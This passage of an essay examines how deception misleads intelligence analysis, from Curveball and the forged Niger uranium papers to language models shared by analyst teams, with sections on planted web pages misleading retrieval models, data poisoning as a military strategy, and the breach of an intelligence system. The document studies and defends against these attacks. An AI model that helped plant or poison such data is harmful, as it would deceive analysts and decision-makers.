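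The CIA also received warnings about Curveball himself. In April 2002 a second foreign service told it that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service that held Curveball said over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that the service would deny this in public.

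CIA officers argued about Curveball at a meeting in December. An operations officer said that nobody had properly vetted him. A biological weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and accurate and that another source supported them. The operations officer objected that the other source confirmed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst prevailed, and a memo on the meeting played down the doubts. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. The National Security Archive (2007) calls them a critical part of the American case for invading Iraq. The CIA's director and deputy director later told the commission that nobody had warned them Curveball might be a fabricator, although the division chief remembered raising the problem with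 both of them.

The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the accident he described. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than four years after the first one.

Curveball does not seem to have been part of an enemy operation. Investigators found no sign that the exile group or any other organisation had directed him to mislead the Americans. The CIA suspected that he wanted asylum, but he said in *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war* (Chulov and Pidd, 2011) that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. A hostile service could still send false reports by the same route, and would probably choose someone who behaved better.

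#### What a model would have found

Suppose American analysts in 2002 had asked a language model about Iraq's alleged mobile weapons plants. The passages it retrieved would probably have come from Curveball's reports or from papers based on them, because no other source had provided as much on the subject. The model could have produced a fluent answer with several accurate citations that all traced back to one man, whom the Americans could not question.

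The model might not have found the doubts. Many were in CIA operational messages that analysts at other agencies could not see, and a model with the same access could not have seen them either. The lunch was a conversation, so the model could have found what was said there only if someone had written it down. Even a warning in the archive might not have helped, because a search for weapons plants could return the exile-group source's report without the separate notice about its author.

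Correcting the files would also have been difficult. After the war, DIA began to reissue fabricators' reports with the warning attached. But the commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which sources each finished paper or briefing relied on. An agency that withdraws a report today would also need to find every AI-written summary based on it. If the agency had trained a model on its files, deleting the report would not remove what the model had learned from it.

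### The forged uranium papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, an allied service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the same deal.

Anyone who compared the forged documents with the allied service's reports would have found that they matched. This was circular reporting, because the reports were based on the forgeries, as the CIA later concluded.

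The forgeries were poor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them almost at once from the flawed letterheads, misspelled words and forged signatures. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau had told other agencies in October 2002 that it seriously doubted the papers, but the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal without examining the papers. The CIA withdrew the three reports in April 2003, after the invasion.

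A language model could probably have caught the wrong weekday if given the document. But the CIA officers who first received the papers didn't keep copies or send any to headquarters, because the embassy had already passed the papers to the State Department. A model searching the CIA's files at that point would have found the allied service's reports but not the forgeries they were based on.

A claim can also become hard to trace before any agency collects it. Meier describes Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign to convince the world that AIDS came from a US Army laboratory. The story appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983 and spread to newspapers in Africa and South America. Two East German biologists published supposed proof in 1986, and the American broadcaster CBS mentioned the story in 1987. An agency that filed the newspaper articles and the biologists' publication would have had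 items from several continents, with little in the text to connect them to Moscow.

### Three documents from one agent

In an invented case, an agent who secretly works for the enemy tells a handler that a missile brigade's launchers are in a repair depot until summer. The agency includes this claim in a weekly summary but leaves out the agent's code number. It sends the summary to an ally, which repeats the claim in its own assessment and sends that back. An analyst then asks a model whether anything corroborates the agent's report.

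| Document | What it says | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Field report, 3 March | An agent says the launchers are in a repair depot until summer | The agent |
| Weekly summary, 10 March | The brigade is "reportedly" under repair | The field report |
| Allied assessment, 2 April | The brigade is "unlikely to be ready before summer" | The weekly summary |

The model finds three documents from two countries, with different dates, wording and authors. Each has an accurate label showing who wrote it and when. If the model relies on those labels, it may well present them to the analyst as three reports that agree, including one from an ally.

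This mistake can have a large effect. On the same assumptions as in the Fortitude example (even odds at the start, and a report three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false), one report makes the claim 75 percent probable. Counting the three documents as independent raises that to 96 percent, which moves the judgment from "likely" to beyond "very likely".

Even 75 percent is too high if the agent might be working for the enemy. Suppose an honest agent would send this report 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, while an enemy-controlled agent would send it either way. If the chance of enemy control is one in five, the report raises the odds only to about 1.9 to 1, or 65 percent.

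The model can count the three documents as one report only if it has a provenance record for the claim itself. The record has to identify the original source and link each later document to the one it drew on. It should also give the date of the supposed launcher sighting, because the April document contains nothing newer than March.

The model also needs a record of whether the ally had its own evidence and which part of the claim that evidence supports. If an allied satellite had photographed launchers in the depot, the April assessment would be partly independent, and treating it as a copy would discard real evidence. A photograph of an ordinary repair depot would show that the depot exists but not that it held launchers, much as the evidence cited for Curveball showed only that he had been at a particular place.

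Services often remove this information because it could expose an agent. An agency could instead attach a coded label that shows when two reports share a source without identifying it. But the ally would have to keep the label on its own reports, and it might not want to reveal how much of its work relies on other countries' sources.

A study of search agents by Chen and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether models detect this kind of dependence. Planted pages that openly led back to a single fake institution misled models more often than pages that seemed independent. The institution's apparent authority may explain the difference, and the study tested product recommendations, not intelligence reports. Still, the visible links between the pages did not lead the models to discount them enough to cancel out that advantage, and in an agency's files somebody may have removed such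 links altogether.

### The breach disclosed in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had breached a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse open-source material. According to the Straits Times reprint, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), the breach exposed unclassified information from the CIA and at least two other spy agencies.

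Officials have confirmed little, and only anonymously. In Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a CIA official acknowledged "a disruption to an unclassified network" and said that the agency had resolved it. An ODNI official said that the incident had not disrupted critical capabilities or classified systems. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said that the exposure was limited. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said that the disruption was over.

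SecurityWeek's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026) reports that it is unclear who was responsible for the breach or exactly what information they obtained. According to an AI-generated summary above the Straits Times article, investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it.

As of early December, nobody had publicly reported that the hackers altered any data. The officials discussed exposure and disruption but did not say whether the stored records were still accurate. The breach is therefore evidence that outsiders can get into a system like this, but not that they have used one to insert false information.

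A deceiver could benefit from reading the system without changing anything in it. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns about American intelligence priorities and blind spots. He added that such networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the internet. No official has said that the hackers obtained analysts' searches. An intruder who had them could see which obscure places and units analysts were asking about, and so where a few planted pages might matter. Later searches could show whether analysts had taken up the planted story, giving the deceiver some of the feedback that Fortitude's planners got from decrypted messages.

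An intruder who could edit an agency's files could mislead an analyst without a convincing agent or a forged letter. The intruder could remove the warning from a fabricator's report, or change a source label so that one agent looked like two, without changing the text of any report. But the intruder would have to escape notice, and an agency with backups could compare them with the current files.

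### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that when AI analyzes large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. They point out that militaries and intelligence agencies around the world are building AI into their decisions. The US military uses the Maven system for targeting and other tasks, and Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI tools to support decisions.

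They argue that planting one false entry becomes more worthwhile when software uses the same data for many decisions. This argument does not depend on a known attack.

Bresnick and Probasco also warn of consequences for civilian uses of data. One reason, according to the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, is that civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets, so corrupted data rarely stays in the system the attacker targeted. Intelligence agencies buy commercial satellite images and other data feeds, so they could import a falsehood planted for a different customer.

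Governments may want to use data poisoning as well as defend against it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses covert American efforts to make rivals' military AI less reliable, and says that the United States must expect similar attempts against its own. If an intelligence service planted false data in a shared source, its own analysts or its allies might collect that data without knowing where it came from.

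## Why would one false story mislead many analysts at once?

When ten teams of analysts make their mistakes on different questions, the nine that are right can usually correct the one that is wrong. But if the teams share a model, several may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. This tendency of analysts or models to be wrong on the same questions in the same way is called correlated error, and it can make a community of analysts easier to deceive even if no single team has become less accurate.

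### Ten teams and one model

Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams in different agencies are assessing whether a neighbour is about to attack, and the neighbour has planted a story that its army is only on exercise. The story has a 30% chance of fooling each team. If the teams err independently, it fools three of the ten on average. The chance that it fools six or more is only 4.7%, and the chance that it fools all ten is about six in a million.

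We can now give all ten teams the same model, which the story also has a 30% chance of fooling. If the model is fooled, each team accepts its wrong answer with probability 0.8. If the model is right, each team still errs with probability 0.086, perhaps because its analysts trusted some other source. Each team's total risk is still 30% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086). But the story now fools a majority of the teams 29% of the time, about six times as often as before, and all ten about 3% of the time.

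The chance that the story fools nobody also rises, from 3% to 28%. The shared model doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them more likely to happen together. An agency that scored each team's accuracy over many such questions would notice no difference, but a minister who acts on the majority view would be much more likely to be misled.

### How many independent judges are ten teams worth?

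The correlation between two teams' errors, written *r*, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. When every pair among *n* teams has the same *r*, the teams are together worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely it scatters. Averaging ten independent judgments cuts the variance of a single judgment to a tenth. Averaging correlated judgments cuts it by less, and the formula gives the number of independent judgments that would have cut it by the same amount.

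In the example, *r* is about 0.51, so ten teams are worth 1.8 independent teams. Hiring more barely helps, since a hundred teams would be worth 1.94 and no number would reach two.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows where such a value of *r* comes from. Some voting theorists imagine an "opinion leader" whom each voter follows with a certain probability, and otherwise the voter relies on private judgment. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate and judge independently, *r* is that probability squared. The ten-team example is the same model with the language model as leader and a chance of five in seven, or 0.71, that a team takes its answer. (The figure of 0.8 is higher because some teams that ignore the model fall for the story anyway.)

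| Chance that a team takes the model's answer | *r* | What ten teams are worth | Story fools six or more | Story fools all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 8.3% | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 29% | 3% |

A modest fall in reliance on the model reduces *r* a good deal because of the squaring, but the risk that a majority of analysts will be deceived falls more slowly. That risk is still 23% for teams that take the model's answer only half the time.

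The correlation *r* is a useful summary of how much independence a community has lost, but it cannot by itself give the risk of a unanimous mistake. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Suppose that all ten teams paste in the model's answer on 51% of questions, and none of them uses the model on the rest. *r* is still 0.51, but the story now fools a majority 18% of the time and all ten teams 15% of the time.

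### What Condorcet's jury theorem assumes

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, made the classic argument for asking many people. His jury theorem applies when voters choose between two options by majority, vote independently, and all have the same chance of being right, which must be above 50%. Under those conditions, adding voters (in odd-numbered groups) raises the chance of a correct majority toward 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 92% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right more than 99.99% of the time.

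When analysts share a model, their judgments are not independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists shared sources of information as one cause of correlated votes, and notes that adding voters helps little when the correlation is high.

The theorem still holds if voters sometimes follow the leader, and Karge gives a limit on how often they can. If *d* is the margin by which a voter is more likely to choose the right option than the wrong one, the limit is *d*/(1 + *d*). In the ten-team example, *d* is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, so the limit is about 29%. Below it, a large enough number of teams will almost always produce a correct majority. Above it, whenever the story fools the model, more than half the teams can be expected to be wrong too, and adding teams makes a wrong majority more certain. A thousand teams that took the model's answer 71% of the time would reach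 a wrong majority 30% of the time, as often as one team working alone would be wrong.

Deception also threatens the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. That may hold for ordinary work, but a deceiver chooses the question and can keep improving the story until it would fool most analysts. If the story has a 60% chance of fooling each team, the theorem's result reverses, and adding independent teams makes a wrong majority more likely.

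### Can a more accurate model make the group worse?

The ten-team example holds each team's accuracy fixed. But agencies adopt a model because they expect it to make their teams more accurate, and one might hope the added accuracy makes up for the lost independence.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group can make worse decisions overall when its members all use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgment. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

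The proof needs two further assumptions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. Then there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people in total with their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same list, with the same errors, whereas a fresh ranking would give it an independent look at the remaining candidates.

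Kleinberg and Raghavan's result holds even without the unexpected shocks, such as a new crop disease, that people usually worry will make a monoculture fail.

The argument about hiring does not carry over directly to intelligence, because agencies do not compete for conclusions, so two of them can both reach the right one. Even in hiring, the harm may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that the loss does not seem serious. It leaves open how large the loss can be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

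The ten teams can still face a similar conflict between what is good for each and what is good for all. Suppose a better model is fooled only 20% of the time. Each team errs with probability 0.8 when the model is fooled and 0.05 when it is not. Each team's risk of error falls from 30% to 20%, so each has good reason to adopt the model. But the chance that a majority is deceived is 19%, compared with 4.7% when the teams were less accurate and worked separately. An agency that tests a tool only against its own analysts would miss this increased risk of a deceived majority.

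### How often do people follow a wrong answer?

These results depend heavily on the assumption that teams follow a fooled model 80% of the time. Experiments have found ample evidence of both automation bias (relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies) and algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds that included advice. About half of the advice would have agreed with their first answer, so they may have switched nearly twice as often when it disagreed.

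People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. But these were members of the public, and the rates include switches after both good and bad advice.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for civilians. If analysts behaved like the cadets, a shared model would do far less harm than the ten-team example suggests.

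Chatbot users in another experiment followed wrong answers much more often. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate assumed for the ten teams. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

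Nobody had told the participants that the chatbot would give wrong answers, so Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* is wrong to report the experiment as evidence that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong.

The 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistakes alone. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. If two users receive the same answer to the same problem, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.16. Ten users would then be about as informative as four independent ones, which is still a large loss of independence given that people opened the chatbot only half the time.

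#### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the gap between the cadets' 8% and the chatbot users' 80% may arise because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while the chatbot users could ask before forming a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts also made their own estimates first, and they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. But these experiments differed in many other ways, and none of them varied only the timing of the advice.

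Expertise seems to protect people from wrong AI suggestions less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

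The British built up German trust in their double agents in much the same way. A deceiver who targets a shared model doesn't have to build that trust, because analysts will already trust the model for its good answers to other questions. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

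Incentives and immediate feedback can reduce automation bias. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether they were right rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, up from 20%. Analysts have good reasons to be accurate, but they seldom get such quick feedback and may not learn for years whether a judgment about a foreign army was right. Checking also takes work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort.

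Some of the studies that found automation bias are poor guides to professional work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

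So no single rate fits the ten-team example. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research that found acceptance rates of 60 to 80 percent for wrong recommendations in high-stakes settings. The cadets' rate was far lower, and the least experienced radiologists' rate may have been higher.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich that comes closer to analysts' work. Thirty participants received 50 news articles and questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said an ordinary bomb had hit a rebel gas store. Some participants could use a tool built on a language model to search and summarise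 the articles. Under time pressure, participants with the tool wrote better assessments than those without it, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts.

The result shows why an intelligence service would want its analysts to share such a tool, even though Nitzl and colleagues also found the tool weak on ambiguous and contradictory material. Nobody had planted a wrong answer in the tool, so the result doesn't measure how often users would have followed one.

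### How a model can frame the problem

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed question and a small number of possible answers. Analysts often have to work out what the question is. Debora Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a June article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI has moved "upstream" and now affects how analysts frame a problem and construct their options before anyone makes a judgment. (She works at National Intelligence University, and is not the Pfaff of the Army War College.)

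Pfaff compares the model's influence to that of a human colleague, who can shape an analyst's thinking without proposing a conclusion. Unlike a colleague, the model can influence the reasoning repeatedly, consistently and on a large scale. She thinks it may push analysts toward the most common interpretation, and that those who are short of time may accept its text uncritically. The analyst's job then shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging the model's interpretation of it.

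Her article is an argument and reports no experiment, but it identifies a kind of influence that the measured rates of following would not capture. In the example of the fenced compound that really holds missiles, ten teams ask the shared model what the site might be. Because of the planted pages, it suggests a working fuel depot, a disused one or a vehicle park. The teams can disagree sharply about these, and several may reject the answer the model ranked most likely. A researcher who counted how often they overrode the model would conclude that they were healthily independent, even though all ten could have failed to consider missiles.

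An omission like this is harder to notice than a false statement because there is no claim to check. A reader who sees that the teams argued over three possibilities may also wrongly assume that they considered every serious one.

Some research supports Pfaff's worry about shared interpretations. Defense One reports that a March 2026 paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory found that language models can make their users think more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author, said the models may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies that help them spot rare exceptions. Deceptions often depend on the target mistaking an exceptional event for a routine one, for example by taking an invasion force for troops on exercise.

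A model could also make analysts less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants were paid for accuracy. A team that would otherwise have said it did not know what was in the compound might wrongly tell the minister that it holds fuel.

### Different questions, different files and distrust

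The ten-team example overstates the harm of sharing a model because it assumes the teams start out completely independent. Real analysts read many of the same reports and discuss them with one another. Curveball's false claims about Iraqi weapons spread among American agencies without a language model. If *r* was already 0.3, the ten teams were equivalent to only 2.7 independent teams, and a rise to 0.51 would reduce that by about one. The loss could be much larger in a community whose agencies had worked separately.

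Analysts also ask different questions, so some of their searches may never bring up a false story. If only half the teams' questions bring it up, at random, each team is half as likely to take the model's false answer, and *r* falls to a quarter of its value, or about 0.13. Ten teams are then equivalent to 4.7 independent teams instead of 1.8, and the risk that a majority is deceived falls from 29% to about 15%.

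This protection is weaker in a crisis, when it matters most, than in routine work. In a crisis many teams have to answer the same few questions, and a deceiver will have prepared for those. Wording a question differently may not help either, since Nitzl and colleagues report that their tool's answer did not depend on the exact wording. Less consistent models are safer in this respect. Mistral gave eight different answers about the village of Volnoye, so eight analysts who asked it might at least have noticed that their answers differed.

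Separate archives also help. If five teams search one archive and five search another, a false report in the first cannot reach the second group through retrieval. Assume that *r* is still 0.51 within each group and zero between them. The average over all pairs is then about 0.23, and the ten teams are worth 3.3 independent ones. The benefit disappears if the agencies exchange summaries of the false report, or if the falsehood is in the model's training data, which both groups share.

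Analysts may also distrust the tool. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, the researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would endanger many civilians. If distrust lowered the probability from 0.71 to 0.2 that a team accepts the model's answer, *r* would fall to 0.04 and ten teams would be equivalent to 7.4 independent ones.

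That gain in independence can reduce accuracy. The West Point cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong advice, but both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed. Some may have trusted their own eyes instead. An analyst who treated a shared model the same way would be harder to deceive through it but would also ignore many of its accurate warnings.

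## How far does analytic redundancy limit the damage?

Analytic redundancy means having more than one analyst, agency, source, ally or model work on the same question. It can help an intelligence community guard against a shared mistake, but only when they do not all fail for the same reason.

In the earlier example of the missile brigade, an analyst who trusted the enemy's agent thought it 75 percent likely that the launchers were in a repair depot. A second agency that reads the same report and trusts the agent equally will also arrive at 75 percent, so its agreement gives the minister no new evidence about the launchers. A satellite image is much stronger evidence if the enemy has not staged what it shows. If the image shows no launchers at the depot, they could still be under a roof, but such an image might be five times as likely if the agent's claim is false as if it is true. The probability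 that the launchers are there would then fall from 75 percent to about 38 percent.

| More than one | Can catch | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | A weak inference from a planted report | A planted report that is consistent and plausible |
| Agency | A claim that its own specialists can test | A report that every agency receives and none can check |
| Source | A lie told through one channel | A story that the deceiver tells through all of them |
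| Ally | A lie told to one country | A report that the ally merely passed on |
| Model | A falsehood that only one model learned or believed | Planted pages that every model retrieves and believes |

### Aluminium tubes and mobile laboratories

In the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, a second agency caught one mistake and missed another. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, which employs centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes suited centrifuges poorly and closely matched the casings of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the two departments had been right.

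The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes shows when a second agency is useful, although nobody had planted the tubes to deceive the Americans. The tubes had known dimensions, so any agency with the right engineers could compare them with centrifuge and rocket designs. Engineers had nothing to measure in Curveball's claims about mobile biological laboratories, and the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate records no agency's dissent from its judgment that Iraq had biological weapons.

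The dissenters on the tubes still lost. The estimate adopted the view of "most agencies", which gave no extra weight to the Energy Department, where the centrifuge specialists worked. The Army's specialists in ground weapons intelligence made the result worse by wrongly advising that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. Energy still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, so only the State Department rejected that conclusion.

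The public version of the estimate, released that month, said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and did not name the departments. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) counts this as cherry-picking because the disputed assessment became public while the dissents stayed classified. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who also served on the National Security Council staff.

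### Israel's surprise in 1973

Israel had very little redundancy among agencies in 1973, because military intelligence produced the national estimate almost alone. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt massed its army along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. Israel had gone on an expensive alert over a similar build-up that spring, and no attack had followed, which made the exercise more believable in the autumn.

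Some people and sources disagreed with the official view that war was unlikely. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's southern command, wrote two papers in early October arguing that the exercise could be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not send them on. King Hussein of Jordan had warned the Israeli prime minister in person on 25 September. Neither the papers nor the warning changed the official view, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

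The Americans did not see through the exercise either. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reprints some of their reports. On 3 October the CIA circulated a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. The next day a joint intelligence committee judged major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". In its bulletin on the day of the attack, the CIA wrote that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. The United States had its own satellites and spies but made the same mistake as its ally Israel, partly because it reasoned the same way about what an Egyptian leader would consider worthwhile.

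#### Making disagreement somebody's job

After the 1973 war, Israel expanded research in its foreign ministry and its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, so that military intelligence would have competitors. Military intelligence also set up a small unit to argue against its own conclusions, known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "on the contrary". The unit still existed in October 2023, when Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas.

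The United States tried something similar and gave up. Three weeks after the 1973 attack, William Colby, the CIA's director, wrote that the analytical process needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tested a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year on a proposal. According to Marchio, most of the managers the staff interviewed opposed a permanent arrangement. Some said deadlines were too short, and others said an advocate who everyone knows is playing a part drifts toward extreme positions and is easy to ignore. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, about an opposing view that the agencies themselves had no reason to believe.

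That objection is fair for routine papers but weaker when the minority view would be disastrous if true. Several of the sceptics accepted only this use. According to the proposal, managers tended to prefer the versions least likely to have any real effect.

### Team B

A rival team can also do worse than the people it is meant to correct. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts write their own estimates of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret files the agency's analysts used. The most famous panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its organisers picked members who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

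Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It reasonably complained that CIA analysts too readily assumed Soviet planners thought like American ones. But it also predicted that the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in service, a claim that no evidence could count against. Members' views reached the press before the end of the year and gave opponents of arms control an argument against the CIA.

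Curlee treats the period's estimates of the Soviet arsenal as a case of indirect politicization, in which officials press for a harder-line judgment without ordering one. A rival team is an easy way to apply that pressure, since whoever picks its members can largely predict its conclusions.

Team B used the same evidence as the CIA but started from different assumptions, so it would have been poorly placed to notice a false report in the files. It also suspected only that the threat was being understated. A team like that might have been useful in Israel in 1973, when the enemy wanted to look harmless, but in 2002 it would probably have reinforced the false reports that made Iraq look dangerous.

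### Why failures remain

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform of this kind can abolish intelligence failure. He thought many sources of error were dilemmas rather than repairable faults. For example, an agency can avoid surprise by always planning for the worst, but its warnings will then usually be false, and leaders will stop listening.

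Betts made the same kind of argument about multiple advocacy, in which several agencies or advisers argue their cases before a leader. The leader may not have time to hear them all. Hearing several positions does not make ambiguous evidence clearer, and the leader can choose the one that suits existing policy. People also learn to discount a permanent devil's advocate when they hear objections every week. Betts also thought that leaders caused the worst failures, often by dismissing correct estimates.

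King Hussein's warning and the dispute over the tubes fit this account. Curveball fits it less well, because the leaders had no correct estimate of Iraq's biological weapons to dismiss. More sources might have produced one. Betts showed that redundancy cannot guarantee success, but it may still prevent some failures, and reducing a deception's success rate from six in ten to three in ten would be an improvement.

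### How extra checks can backfire

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is about guards at nuclear plants, but most of it applies to analysts too. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards. Sagan warned that this could make the plants less secure, for three reasons. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the passages in which he explains them.

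The first reason is common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying after the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. Boeing weighed this tradeoff for its 777 and chose two engines over three or more. An intelligence service runs a similar risk when it connects its files to an ally's. It gains the ally's sources, but anyone who deceives the ally can now deceive both services, which is how Curveball's claims reached the Americans.

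The second is shirking, since people tend to check less when they know somebody else is also checking. For example, Defense HUMINT left the checking of Curveball to the analysts. An analyst may likewise skip checking a source because three models have cited it.

Third, people take bigger risks when they trust a backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Four managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold stiffened both. A minister who would not order an attack on one agency's word may order it when five agencies agree, even if all five read the same report.

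It is unclear how much these effects matter. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) noted that there were no public data on their strength. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by a twentieth of its current value, the force soon becomes almost perfect. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses but could not supply the missing data.

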